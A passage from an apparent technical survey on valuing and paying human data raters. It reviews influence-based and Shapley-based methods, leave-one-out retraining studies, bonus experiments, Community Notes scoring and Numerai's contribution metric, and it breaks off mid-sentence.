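A developer could use influence scores to help a rater improve, instead of removing the rater's labels. Min and colleagues simulated this with HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people had scored each response for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Their simulated expert, Alice, prefers the response with the higher weighted total of these scores. Her weights are 1.04, 0.46, 0.47 and $-0.33$, so she values correctness most and marks down wordy responses. In one of five versions, the simulated non-expert, Bob, has weights of 1.1, 1, 3.1 and 3, so he gives verbosity almost three times the weight of correctness. Bob labels 8,218 pairs to train a reward model, and 432 pairs labelled by Alice serve as the reference set.

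Bob's labels initially matched Alice's 73% of the time. The researchers split Bob's labels at the median influence into a helpful half and a harmful half. They then trained a linear classifier on the four scores to tell the halves apart, and used its weights as Bob's new weights. His agreement with Alice rose by 15.8% and the reward model's accuracy by 2.2%. The same procedure with two distance-based methods made Bob a worse rater.

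Bob disagreed with Alice on only 27% of pairs, yet the procedure classed half of his labels as harmful, so at least 46% of the "harmful" labels were ones Alice would also have given. The scores were unreliable for single labels but still showed which way Bob's judgement was off, which is encouraging for using them as feedback to raters.

Min and colleagues acknowledge that real raters are unlikely to update their strategy from thousands of influence scores. They also assume that Alice and Bob score every response identically on each criterion. Bob therefore knows as well as Alice which response is more correct and only has to learn to give correctness more weight, whereas a rater who doesn't know the facts needs a different kind of help.

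### Simulated raters with random errors

The planted errors in the reward-model experiments didn't belong to particular raters. Adding up scores by rater should make errors easier to find, because much of the noise in individual scores averages out. Suppose the scores of good and bad labels follow two normal distributions, far enough apart to give an AUC of 0.8. One rater gets 20% of her labels wrong and another gets none wrong. If the developer compares one label from each, hers will score worse only 56% of the time. With 100 labels each, her average will be worse about 94% of the time, if the scores are independent and the two raters work on similar tasks.

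Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Data Distribution Valuation Using Generalized Bayesian Inference*, simulated whole raters. Their method, Generalized Bayes Valuation (GBV), trains a small model $m_r$ on a sample of each rater's labels and measures how well that model suits the reference set $D^*$. The rater's weight is then

$$P(r) \propto p(r)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{T(m_r, D^*)}{\tau}\right)$$

where $p(r)$ is the weight before seeing any data (equal for everyone in their experiments), $T$ is the measure of suitability and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour the best raters. The final model trains on everyone's labels with these weights. GBV looks at each rater alone, so it ignores overlap.

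In the first experiment, five simulated raters each labelled 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes. One made no errors, and the others mislabelled a random 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of their images. In the second, three raters with error rates of zero, one third and two thirds labelled photographs of 200 bird species from the CUB dataset. The reference sets contained 1,000 and 2,000 correctly labelled images respectively.

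Nguyen and Nguyen compared GBV with equal weights and three earlier methods. DAVINZ and LAVA value data without training the final model, and MMD measures the distance between a rater's data and the reference set. The final models had these accuracies on test images:

| Weights from | CIFAR-10 | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 74.4% | 52.5% |
| DAVINZ | 74.8% | 52.1% |
| LAVA | 74.7% | too slow to run |
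| MMD | 76.0% | 52.6% |
| GBV | 77.9% | 57.6% |

GBV also took less than a second per rater on CIFAR-10. In another experiment, the raters swapped error rates at random at each of four stages. Updating the weights at every stage gave better models than keeping the first weights or averaging the weights over time.

These are good results for an easy task. A rater who gets 80% of images wrong would fail any quality check, and the reference sets came from the same source as the test images, so they matched them perfectly. The comparison also omits the most obvious alternative, using some of the correctly labelled images as control questions. With purely random errors, this would probably have worked about as well.

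Nguyen and Nguyen also tried replacing the trusted reference set with pooled samples of all five raters' labels. The resulting values still correlated at 0.87 with the test accuracy of models trained on each rater's labels, although five raters are very few for a correlation. About 40% of the pooled labels were wrong, but the errors were random and spread over nine wrong classes, so the right class was still by far the most common. Errors shared by most of the raters would not have spread out this way.

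GBV could miss consistent errors even with a perfect reference set, and tests with random errors can't reveal this problem. The main experiments use a suitability measure called LEEP, which estimates how the small model's labels correspond to the reference labels and scores the model after converting between them. If a rater always called cats dogs and dogs cats, her model's answers would convert perfectly to the reference labels. She should therefore get about the same weight as a rater who made no errors, and her swapped labels would go into the final model.

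### Errors that follow a pattern

Influence functions can find labelling errors that all go in the same direction if the reference set is clean. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) relabelled 20% of the nines as fours in a set of handwritten fours and nines. They averaged each training label's influence over the test images that the model got wrong. One threshold flagged almost 90% of the planted errors and only 0.4% of the correct labels. The researchers had picked this network because wrong labels harmed it more clearly than the other networks they tried, which probably improved the result. They also marked 20% of the chest X-rays showing fluid around the lungs as healthy, and the wrong labels again tended to have more harmful scores.

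Other methods don't need a reference set because they look for labels that don't fit what the model has learned. *Self-influence* measures how much training on a labeled example reduces the loss on that same example, and *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) used it to find errors after randomly changing 10% of a dataset's labels. A wrong label often has high self-influence because the model has to change more to fit it, but the same is true of a correct label on an unusual example.

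*PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates during training the probability that each preference label is reversed. With 20% of labels reversed, its AUC was 0.731. Min and colleagues got a similar figure for sycophancy using influence functions, but on a different dataset and with a different kind of error.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested several such methods on artificial data in which the chance of a reversal depended on features of the responses, much as it would with raters misled by length or tone. Its own method had the lowest error, after tuning on clean data. When the level of these reversals reached 0.4, no method could recover the direction of the true preferences, because the errors then form a pattern that a model can learn.

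### Labelling rules as raters

Automatic labelling rules are an earlier analogue of simulated raters. To reduce manual labelling, developers sometimes write rules such as "if an image-tagging service finds a vehicle, label the picture as containing no animal". Each rule labels some of the examples, makes mistakes and contradicts other rules, much as raters do. Guan and Koudas (2024), in *WeShap*, used Shapley values to identify which rules help. The datasets came with correct labels to check against, although the rules' errors were not planted.

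Retraining for every group of rules would take too long, so WeShap values are exact Shapley values for a simpler system. In this system the rules vote on each training example, and a nearest-neighbour classifier labels each reference example by averaging the votes on the training examples most similar to it. Suppose two rules disagree about the training picture most similar to a reference picture that contains no animal. The rule that voted "no animal" raises the probability of the right answer from 0.5 to 1 if it is added before the other rule, or from 0 to 0.5 if it is added after. Its value is therefore $+0.5$ and the other rule's is $-0.5$.

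The system never checks whether the training picture contains an animal. A vote counts as correct if it matches the label of a nearby reference example, so an accurate vote on an unusual picture can count against the rule that produced it.

Guan and Koudas tested WeShap on nine datasets, each with 56 to 296 rules. They ranked the rules, trained models on larger and larger groups of the top-ranked ones, and averaged the models' accuracy. With a standard method for combining the rules' labels, ranking by WeShap gave 76.8%, compared with 73.0% for ranking by the rules' own accuracy and 72.1% for a random order. WeShap's advantage was largest on datasets where similar examples tend to share a label.

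A rule's accuracy can be a poor guide to its effect on the model. In a case study on finding pictures of animals, the rule "outdoor pictures contain no animals" was right 66% of the time but had a negative value, and removing it raised the model's accuracy from 93.4% to 94.1%. Guan and Koudas also constructed an example in which a rule that is right only about half the time is essential, because it labels examples close to the boundary between the classes. Without it, the model puts the boundary in the wrong place. If raters are like these rules, a developer who dismissed the least accurate one could make the model worse.

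Guan and Koudas also compared removing whole rules with discarding only their harmful votes. Using all the rules unchanged gave an average accuracy of 73.4% on separate test data. Keeping only the rules with the highest WeShap values raised this to 79.2%, and discarding only the harmful votes raised it to 84.6%. Training on correct labels gave 88.9%. By analogy, a developer might gain much more from dropping some of a rater's labels than from dropping the rater. As few as 50 labelled reference examples were enough for an average gain of 5.7 points.

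### How far the simulations resemble real labelling

Real preference data may contain many more errors than these experiments planted in reward-model training data. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) cites an estimate that 20–40% of it is noisy, while Min and colleagues reversed only 4–7% of labels. Real raters don't have fixed error rates either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that raters' demographics, politics and psychology explained almost none of the inconsistency in their ratings of harmful content. The more consistent raters also tended to see more harm, so removing inconsistent raters to reduce noise also made the standard stricter, and it changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

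The developer's own reference data can be noisy too. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, added random noise to the inputs of reference examples but left their labels correct. The Shapley values of the training data shrank towards zero, and fewer were positive. Raters paid a fixed rate per unit of value would earn less because the developer had a poor reference set. Shen and colleagues propose a correction that restores the original spread of the values and share of positive ones, but it requires the values computed with the clean reference set, and a developer who had those wouldn't need the correction.

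Experiments with people are needed to show how raters would respond to being paid this way. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked AI-generated suggestions for tables of emissions data, and offering performance-based payments to the best of them made no meaningful difference to their accuracy. However, those payments depended on how well people did the task rather than on how their work affected a model.

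## Retraining with real raters removed or separated

Very few researchers have retrained a model without particular people's labels and reported how its score changed. The clearest examples come from computer vision. For language models, researchers have trained separate models on labels from different groups of people or on different datasets. These comparisons are informative, but they don't give any one rater's leave-one-out value.

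### Leaving out groups of document raters

Tschirschwitz, Benz and colleagues (2023), in *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?*, trained models to find and outline 19 kinds of layout element in historical documents. Their dataset, TexBiG, has 1,922 training pages. At least two raters labelled each page, and a third or fourth labelled pages where the first two disagreed too much.

The researchers divided the raters into four groups of one to three people and trained a model without each group in turn. They tested the models on 200 new pages, using the combined labels of five experts as the reference. They scored the models by average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a model finds the right elements and outlines them closely.

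The best of the four models was the one trained without group B, which had drawn 38.4% of all the annotations. To turn this into a leave-one-out value, one needs the score of a model trained on everyone's labels, and the paper contains two candidates. Models trained with two sets of labels per page averaged 41.9 over five random versions of the data, and the best of the five reached 43.3. In a separate experiment, a model trained on all the labels scored 43.6. The choice between them changes the sign of most of the values:

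| Group left out | Share of annotations | AP without the group | Value if the full score is 41.9 | Value if the full score is 43.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26.8% | 42.4 | −0.5 | +1.2 |
| B | 38.4% | 44.1 | −2.2 | −0.5 |
| C | 18.2% | 42.6 | −0.7 | +1.0 |
| D | 16.7% | 43.1 | −1.2 | +0.5 |

With the lower baseline, every group made the model worse. With the higher one, only B did.

Tschirschwitz and colleagues take the result as a sign that developers should choose precise raters. That may be right, but the groups also differed in size and in the pages they labelled. Group B drew about 14 annotations per page and group C fewer than 8, so B either had busier pages or marked more elements on similar ones. Removing B probably left many pages with only one set of labels, which may itself have improved the results. Models trained on one randomly chosen set of labels per page averaged 42.7,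 slightly better than the 41.9 for models trained on two sets.

A fairer test of B would remove the same number of labels at random and compare the results. The closest available comparison is with models trained on about half of the labels, chosen at random in several ways. These models averaged between 39.7 and 42.7, so 44.1 is high for a reduced dataset. But the 44.1 score appears to come from a single run, and with the full data the best of five runs can beat the average by 1.4 points, so the evidence against B is suggestive at most.

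TexBiG also had more labels than the model needed, so losing a group did little harm. But in the same paper's experiments on chest X-rays, having two radiologists label each image instead of one raised the average score from 13.4 to 14.8. In a project like that, even a mediocre rater might have a positive value.

### Leaving out one rater at a time

In *Assessing Data Quality of Annotations With Krippendorff's Alpha*, Nassar, Pavon-Harr and colleagues (2019) avoided some of these problems by having four trained professionals label the same images. The raters drew boxes around people, vehicles and bicycles in footage from the Stanford Drone Dataset. The researchers then trained an object detector four times, leaving out one rater's labels each time.

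Rater 1 disagreed most with the others. Average agreement among the four raters was 0.575 (Krippendorff's alpha). Leaving out rater 1 raised it by 0.078, while leaving out any of the others lowered it slightly.

The researchers tested each detector against the labels that came with the dataset and against new labels from raters 2, 3 and 4. The F1 scores below combine precision (the share of the detector's boxes that are right) and recall (the share of real objects it finds). The last two columns use the labels of one rater picked at random from those three.

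| Rater left out | Original labels | A colleague's labels | A colleague's labels, number of boxes limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The researchers didn't train a detector on all four raters' labels, so we can't calculate leave-one-out values, but we can still rank the raters. Measured against the original labels, rater 1 was the most valuable, because the detector trained without her labels did worst. Measured against a colleague's labels, she was the least valuable, but only after the researchers limited the number of boxes each detector could draw.

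They introduced this limit because detectors trained with rater 1's labels drew over 40% more boxes. The extra boxes helped these detectors find more of the objects in the original labels, with a recall of 0.61 to 0.63 compared with 0.49 for the detector trained without her labels. The original labels also followed a different standard. For example, they included a bicycle only if someone was riding it, so a detector that correctly found a parked bicycle lost points.

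Nassar and colleagues conclude that agreement between raters can help developers select training data that gives more precise models, but their test is biased towards that conclusion. The detector trained without rater 1 learned from the same three people who supplied the new reference labels, while each of the other detectors learned from two of them and rater 1. Even if all four raters had been equally accurate, the first detector would have had an advantage in predicting labels from raters 2, 3 and 4. The differences are also small, and without repeated runs it is unclear how many would remain with a different random seed.

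### Training separate models on different groups

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained separate language models on the ratings of different demographic groups. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five responses to prompts about gender on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. They paired higher-rated with lower-rated responses and trained seven models, of 1 to 14 billion parameters, on these pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO).

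In each comparison, the two groups supplied equal numbers of ratings. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' responses, giving toxicity a number from 0 to 1 and marking emotional awareness as present or absent. Averaged over the seven models, the differences were:

- Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's ($p = 0.002$).
- Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ($p = 0.010$).
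- Models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on Black participants' ($p = 0.001$).

In all three cases, the model trained on the stricter group's ratings scored better. Women had rated the same responses as more toxic than men had, and liberal and White participants had given lower ratings for emotional awareness. Which model is better depends on whose judgement should count. This experiment used GPT-4o-mini's, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time on a sample of 50 responses.

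These results show that who the raters are can measurably change a language model, but they don't show what a group adds to a dataset that already contains everyone else's ratings. Training on one group alone measures that group's marginal contribution when its ratings are added first, whereas a leave-one-out value measures its contribution when they are added last. Agreement on toxicity within each group was also low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.33 to 0.44, so a group's effect is a poor guide to the effect of any one member.

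Ali and colleagues also varied what they did when people disagreed about a response, which happened in about 85% of cases. They compared each resulting model's toxicity with that of the same model before training:

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Use the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | −0.146 |
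| Keep only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

The unanimous set did badly at least partly because it was so small. Size doesn't explain why averaging beat the majority rating, since both give one rating per response. A more likely reason is that averaging keeps some information about the minority's view.

The gap of 0.084 between keeping every rating and using the majority is more than twice the gap between models trained on women's and men's ratings. Majority voting also affects how individuals are valued. A rater whom the others outvote on every response has no effect on the training data, so her leave-one-out value is zero even if she was right every time. The training algorithm also made a large difference. When the researchers trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, lowered it by only 0.020.

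### Nine preference datasets and nine training runs

Training a separate model on each source can be enough to estimate Shapley values, under certain assumptions. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025) show how to do this for DPO and related methods in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*. Their method cuts the number of training runs for $n$ sources from $2^n - 1$, one for every possible group of sources, to $n$ (from 511 to 9 for nine sources).

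The method relies on a property of the DPO loss. The loss depends on the trained model $\pi$ only through the log-ratio

$$h(x, y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

and only through the difference between its values for the preferred and rejected responses. Let $f_i$ be the log-ratio that minimises the loss on source $i$. The reference model appears nowhere else in the loss, so the same $f_i$ is best whichever model training starts from. Training on source $i$ therefore multiplies the probability of each response by $\exp(f_i(x,y))$ and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

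Now suppose the developer trains on the sources one after another, using the model from each stage as the reference model for the next. Each stage multiplies in one more factor. Starting from the base model $\pi_0$ and using the sources in group $S$, the result is

$$\pi_S(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\Big(\sum_{i \in S} f_i(x, y)\Big)$$

The order of the sources makes no difference to the sum. The developer also needs to know only how training on each source alone changes the base model. Write $\Delta_i$ for the amount by which training on source $i$ alone changes the log-probability of a response, and $\Delta_S$ for the amount by which training on every source in $S$ changes it. Then

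$$\Delta_S = c_S + \sum_{i \in S} \Delta_i$$

where $c_S$ is the same for every response to a prompt and so has no effect on their ranking. For example, suppose the base model gives responses A and B equal probability. One source alone makes A four times as likely as B, and another alone makes it half as likely. Training on both would make A twice as likely as B, and no one needs to train that model to find out.

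The proof assumes that every stage reaches a unique best solution, which real training doesn't do, so Tamine and colleagues checked the formula on four small language models. They compared its predictions with models actually trained on groups of three, six and nine sources, measuring how strongly each model favoured one response over another on 512 held-out pairs. Neither the prediction errors nor the differences caused by reordering the sources were ever more than twice the average difference between repeated runs with different random seeds.

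A bigger concern is that training on sources in sequence can give a different result from the usual pooling of all labels. Suppose two sources contain the same pair of responses, A and B, and 70% of the labels in each source favour A. Suppose also that DPO training fits the labels exactly, with $\beta = 1$ and a base model that is indifferent between the two responses. Pooled training then gives A a probability of 70%. In sequential training, the first source moves the probability to 70% and the second multiplies the odds by 7:3 again, which raises it to 84%, so agreement between the sources makes the model's preference stronger than the labels in either one.

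In a test with the smallest model, this mattered little. Sequential and pooled models ranked the two responses differently on 1.3% of pairs when there were three sources and 3.0% when there were nine. But those sources contained different prompts. A labelling project usually has more than nine raters, and they often judge the same pairs, so the rankings could differ considerably more often.

To calculate the values, Tamine and colleagues generated 16 responses to each prompt from the base model. For every group of sources, they used the formula to find the response that a model trained on that group would rank highest. A reward model then scored the chosen responses, and their average score was the group's utility. They did this with three reward models: Skywork-Reward-V2, GRM and UltraRM.

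The values were broadly similar under all three reward models. For Qwen2.5, sources with a large positive value under one reward model tended to have positive values under the others. Several sources, including most of those drawn from FLAN, a collection of language tasks, had values near zero under all three. The main difference was that ShareGPT and UltraChat, two collections of chatbot conversations, had values clearly different from the other sources' under UltraRM.

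UltraRM comes from the same project as the training data, UltraFeedback, so it may share some of the preferences in that data. If so, a source could be valued more highly for agreeing with the people or models whose preferences trained UltraRM. The sources also kept their original, unequal sizes, so some of the differences in value may simply reflect how many examples each had.

The nine sources are collections of prompts rather than raters, and a language model scored the responses in UltraFeedback. Applying the method to 40 raters would take 40 training runs. The developer would still need to sample groups of raters, but could score each group without further training.

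### One rater's effect and the noise between runs

A short literature search found no study that removed one real rater at a time and retrained the reward model. The closest is *RE-PO* (2025), which trained language models on MultiPref, a dataset of preference labels from 227 people. The method estimates each rater's reliability during training and gives less weight to labels from unreliable raters. Llama-3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval, a standard test of chatbot responses, was 44.4% with this method and 39.3% with ordinary DPO. The method estimated that most raters were highly reliable and gave a sizeable minority less weight. The result suggests that weighting raters differently is useful, but the method adjusted all 227 weights at once, so the gain can't be divided among individual raters.

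The gap in the literature may exist because a single rater's effect is probably smaller than the random variation between training runs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives an idea of this variation. The same raters labelled three similar sets of preference data, and reward models trained on them differed by up to 0.6 points.

Suppose 40 raters supply equal numbers of labels, and doubling the data would raise a reward model's accuracy by 1 point. Dropping an average rater removes 2.5% of the labels and lowers accuracy by about 0.04 points. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, a developer who trains one model with her labels and one without has a 47% chance of finding that the model with her labels is less accurate. A bonus based on that comparison would depend almost entirely on chance. Distinguishing her effect from zero would take about 540 runs with her labels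 and 540 without.

The results of the study by Ali and colleagues, which used real people, are similar. Training on all the toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, or 0.0002 per participant. The $p$-value for the difference between women's and men's ratings implies a standard error of about 0.011, roughly 50 times the per-participant effect. A difference between groups of hundreds of people was detectable, but one participant's contribution would have been far too small to detect.

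Research on single training examples shows how hard such small effects are to measure. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that estimating one example's leave-one-out effect to within $\sigma$ takes on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ trained models, so halving the error requires four times as many. In a test on images of handwritten digits, *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) compared the effects of removing single examples with the randomness of training and found an average $p$-value of 0.761. But when *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) trained a small network many times without each of several examples, averaging over enough runs made the differences visible.

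Developers can reduce the noise by starting both models from the same weights and showing them the data in the same order. *LoRIF* (2026) did this when measuring the effects of 50 examples from a training set of 1,024 text sequences, but still used 50 random seeds, for a total of 2,550 training runs. Each example was about 0.1% of the data, close to the share that each of Ali and colleagues' participants supplied.

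Larger groups are also easier to measure, because removing them has a bigger effect. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) found that attribution estimates matched the results of retraining much less well when researchers removed only one example. This favours valuing teams of raters, as Vincent and Hecht suggest for other reasons. It also makes leave-one-out more practical for a team of four, like the one that labelled the drone images, than for a team of 40.

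The effect of a rater with unusual expertise may be easier to measure than her share of the labels suggests. Suppose one rater supplied all the tax labels, and they raised the model's accuracy on tax questions from 60% to 75%. If tax makes up 2% of the reference set, her effect on overall accuracy is 0.3 points, which a single pair of runs could easily miss. On a separate set of several hundred tax questions, the 15-point difference would probably be obvious after a few runs. But the developer would need to know in advance which questions to test.

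## How raters are scored and paid in practice

Companies that train language models mostly judge raters by inspecting their labels rather than by measuring how those labels affected a model. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes expert checks as the industry's main method of quality control. The expert, who may be a manager or a senior rater, reviews a sample of each rater's work. According to the paper, it is nearly impossible to assess a rater reliably from the final model's performance. Developers pool each rater's labels with those of other raters, often add AI-generated data, and then test the model on dozens of metrics. It is unclear whether any developer pays raters by their measured effect, because AI companies rarely publish their contracts with raters.

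The usual pay arrangements are simpler. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) says that major AI companies employ teams of full-time raters. Crowdworkers on platforms such as Prolific often earn a fixed sum per task, sometimes with a small bonus. Raters who seem careless can lose their access to the work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Reddit user who had worked for Outlier, a labelling company, and who wrote that people tried to cheat and then complained about losing their access and pay. One anonymous post is weak evidence of how often this happens.

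Developers can also select raters before the work begins. Ouyang and colleagues chose contractors for OpenAI's InstructGPT partly by how well their judgements agreed with the researchers' own. These contractors had all passed the same screening, which may partly explain why the reward models could predict the choices of contractors whose ratings were left out of training.

### Expert checks, repeated questions and unpaid users

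Expert checks work badly when the choice between two responses is largely a matter of taste. Suppose an expert and a careful rater each have a 70% chance of picking the more popular response. They will agree on only 58% of pairs. A careless rater who guesses on a fifth of her pairs will agree with the expert on 56.4%. To tell the two raters apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction, the expert would have to check about 10,000 pairs from each, which is ten weeks of work for someone who labels 1,000 pairs a week.

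Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate a more optimistic bound by assuming the checker knows exactly what share of people would prefer each response. Even this checker would need 100 to 500 pairs per rater on three of the four preference datasets they examined. They point out that a company that could afford so many expert labels could hire the experts as raters, but would then need someone to check the experts.

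One proposal is to show each rater some of the same pairs twice. If a careful rater repeats her choice 90% of the time, a rater who guesses on a fifth of her pairs will repeat her choice 82% of the time. The developer can then tell the two apart with about 200 repeated pairs and doesn't need an expert. But the method depends on careful raters being consistent. If they repeat only 68% of their choices, like the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the developer needs about 1,900 repeated pairs.

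A rater can also be consistent without being careful. Rater B, who always picks the longer response, would get a perfect score. The statistical model behind the method treats carelessness as random guessing, so the method can't detect a rater who applies a careless rule consistently.

Some preference labels come from ordinary users, whom developers can neither pay nor test in the usual way. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better. The developer doesn't control what users ask, so it can't slip in questions with known answers or make people judge the same pair again. Cai and Li suggest generating the two responses with models of different strength and counting how often each user picks the stronger one:

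$$P(\text{user picks the stronger model}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is how often fully attentive users would pick the stronger model and $\eta$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If $\mu$ is 0.7 and a user picks the stronger model 60% of the time, the formula gives her an attentiveness of 0.5. The developer then trains only on labels from users who seem attentive. However, a fully attentive user for whom the two models are more evenly matched would get the same score. Cai and Li's main analysis rules this out by assuming that $\mu$ is the same for everyone, although they suggest grouping users when it varies.

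### Turning checks into bonuses

Liu, Wang and colleagues also work out how a company should base pay on such checks. In their model, a rater decides how often to label carefully, being careful takes effort, and the company sees only the results of $n$ checks. A *binary contract* pays a fixed bonus if the rater passes an overall test, while a *linear contract* pays in proportion to her average result. They compare each contract with an ideal in which the company can observe the rater's care directly. The company's loss relative to this ideal shrinks in proportion to

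$$\text{binary: } \frac{1}{\sqrt{I\,n \log n}} \qquad\qquad \text{linear: } \frac{1}{I\,n}$$

where $I$ is the Fisher information, a measure of how much one check reveals about the rater's care. Once $n$ is large enough for these formulas to apply, going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the loss by a factor of about 2.3 under the binary contract and 4 under the linear one.

The binary contract does worse because raters adjust to the pass mark. With a long test, a very careful rater is almost certain to pass, so she can save effort by relaxing until she is only a little above the mark. She then runs some risk of missing the bonus, and because the model assumes that raters dislike risk, the company has to pay her more to accept it. A linear contract spreads the payment over all the checks, so one unlucky result loses her less money. But Liu, Cai and colleagues note that it gives the company less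 control over how careful she is.

These results, like the truthfulness theorems for payment by effect, don't help with a rater who works hard but is wrong, because quality in the model is the share of pairs that the rater judges with care.

### Two experiments with bonuses

The simplest check to tie to a bonus is a set of questions with known answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues argue that such questions should have clear answers and look like the rest of the work. They suggest selecting pairs on which a reward model is very confident, then having experts filter them. They recommend a few dozen to a hundred questions, because raters can exploit a smaller set.

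They tested part of this idea with 90 people on Prolific, who each compared nine pairs of responses and picked the safer one. Two of the nine were test questions, and anyone who got both right received a bonus worth half of the base payment. For 45 people, the test questions looked like all the others. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular response. The researchers then measured accuracy on the remaining seven pairs:

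| Type of test question | Accuracy of people who passed | Accuracy of people who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The people who passed were more accurate in both versions, by 11 points with the disguised questions and 7 with the instructions. With so few participants and only seven pairs each, the difference between these gaps could easily be due to chance. Everyone could earn a bonus, so the experiment doesn't test whether the bonus made people more careful.

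The reward model was more than 99.99% confident about both test pairs, so the test measured how careful raters were on pairs where the developer least needed them. A developer who uses such a test has to assume that raters who are careful on easy pairs are also careful on harder ones.

*Bias in the Loop*, a larger experiment, did test the effect of a bonus. Its 2,784 participants checked supposedly AI-generated figures for companies' greenhouse gas emissions. Everyone earned £1.95, and a random half were also told that the most accurate 10% would get another £0.75. Those offered the bonus corrected the figures very slightly more often but were not more accurate.

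The researchers suggest that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach. For someone with an average chance of winning, it was worth 7.5p, or about 4% of base pay. They also think participants may already have been trying their best. People caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the labelling rules, which more money wouldn't teach them. Earlier studies of performance pay for crowdworkers had mixed results, so this experiment is mainly evidence against small prizes for a few winners on a difficult task. A reliable bonus for each correct answer might work better.

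### Community Notes: scoring raters by the final result

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, has no payments, but it scores raters on a large scale. Contributors write short notes that add context to posts, and other contributors rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The system doesn't simply count votes. As Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auditing the Auditors*, it models the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$ as

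$$r_{un} = \mu + h_u + i_n + f_u \cdot g_n$$

where $\mu$ is a constant, $h_u$ is the user's general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and $f_u \cdot g_n$ is how well the note fits the user's viewpoint. The remainder, $i_n$, is the note's own helpfulness. In the version they describe, X displays a note if $i_n$ is at least 0.4. A note that only one political side likes will usually miss this threshold, because the model attributes much of its support to shared viewpoint.

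The system then uses the result to judge the raters. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, in a version of the official guide from 2024, gives each rater the score

$$\frac{s - 10h}{t}$$

Here $t$ is the number of the rater's valid ratings, $s$ is how many of those matched the note's final status, and $h$ is the number of notes she rated helpful that other raters overwhelmingly marked as harassment or abuse. Raters need a score of at least 0.66, and at least ten ratings in total, for their ratings to count in a second round of scoring that gives more weight to people with good records. Someone with 20 matches out of 30 scores 0.67 and passes. If she had also rated one abusive note as helpful, she would need to match all 30 to pass.

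A rating is valid only if the rater made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note received a status. Without this rule, people could wait for the outcome and then agree with it. If a note later switches between helpful and not helpful, ratings made before the switch become valid and are compared with the new status, so a rater's score can fall because other people changed the result.

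In September 2022, Twitter (now X) introduced a separate score called Rating Impact. It rises when a contributor's ratings match a note's final status and falls when they don't, and new contributors must reach a minimum score before they can write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues found signs that raters with minority views then moved towards the majority.

Neither score measures a rater's effect on the outcome. Someone whose rating tipped a note over the threshold gets the same credit as someone who agreed with hundreds of others. To measure a rater's effect, the system would have to recalculate the note's status without her rating. This would be much easier than retraining a language model, but removing most ratings wouldn't change the note's status.

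### Numerai: paying for a contribution to a combined model

Numerai comes much closer to paying people for their effect on a model. The company runs a hedge fund and invites outside data scientists to submit stock predictions, which they can back by staking NMR, Numerai's cryptocurrency. Numerai averages the submissions, weighted by stake, into a Meta Model that the fund uses for trading.

A submission that merely repeats the Meta Model adds nothing, even if it is accurate. The score described in Numerai's *Meta Model Contribution (MMC)* therefore removes the part of a submission that the Meta Model already predicts, and measures how well the rest tracks the actual results. Let $p$ be the submission and $m$ the Meta Model, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let $y$ be the actual results. Then

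$$\text{MMC} = \operatorname{cov}(p, y) - \rho\,\operatorname{cov}(m, y)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between $p$ and $m$. Suppose the Meta Model's covariance with the results is 0.03. A submission that is just as accurate but has a correlation of 0.9 with the Meta Model scores 0.003. One with a covariance of only 0.02 but a correlation of 0.2 with the Meta Model scores 0.014, almost five times as much.

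MMC is closely related to an influence function. Apart from a constant factor, it is the rate at which the Meta Model's correlation with the results would rise if Numerai mixed in a little more of the submission. Numerai can calculate it without retraining because the Meta Model is a weighted average.

The payment rule is in Numerai's *Staking*. For rounds of the main tournament that opened from November 6, 2026, the return on a stake is

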